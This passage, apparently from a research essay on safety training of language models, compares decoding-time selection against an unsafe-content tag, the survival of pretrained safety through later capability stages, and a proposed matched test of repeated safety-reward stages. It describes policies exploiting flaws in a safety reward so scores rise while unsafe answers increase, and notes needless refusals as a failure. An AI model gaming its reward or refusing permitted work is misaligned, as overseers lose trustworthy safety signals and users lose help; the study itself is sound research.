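One other method did select among the model's own outputs. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a special tag into unsafe passages. When the finished model wrote an answer, they repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that tag. Attack success fell to about 8%. This selection applies pressure to a learned safety signal at every token, so it is much more like best-of-n than filtering. It could favour harmful text that the model doesn't associate with the tag.

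All the models had attack success rates near zero before the mathematics stage, and the large differences appeared only afterwards. Safety learned in pretraining survived this capability stage much better than safety learned just before the stage began. If that holds generally, the effects of a classifier's mistakes might survive too, although Maini and colleagues didn't test this.

### What a matched comparison would need

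Suppose a pipeline applies a safety reward in five rounds, and the policy's rate of unsafe answers rises from 3% to 5%. The policy may have exploited the same flaw in the reward in every round. Capability training may instead have erased earlier refusals, or moved the answers outside the safety reward model's training data. The safety score could rise in all of these cases, so a developer might not notice the increase in unsafe answers without a gold measure, such as careful human judgements not used in training. To attribute the increase to repetition, the developer would also need a matched pipeline that applies the safety reward once.

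A direct test would keep the capability stages, the safety reward model and the KL settings the same, and vary only how the safety reward enters:

| Pipeline | Safety stages | Weight of safety in each | Total safety pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Repeated | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If total pressure causes the damage, the divided pipeline should end up about as safe as the single stage, and the repeated one should be less safe. If only per-stage pressure matters, the repeated pipeline should match the single stage. The judges would also have to count needless refusals, the failure that Bai and colleagues encountered.

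None of the studies described above makes this comparison, and a direct test may not yet exist. Sam and colleagues come close by varying when safety interventions begin in a pretraining run of 600 billion tokens, from the start to 60% of the way through. Starting earlier seemed to improve capability. But an earlier start also gives the model more safety data, so timing and amount change together. The interventions also change the training text instead of maximising a score, so the study doesn't show how many stages can safely share one reward model.
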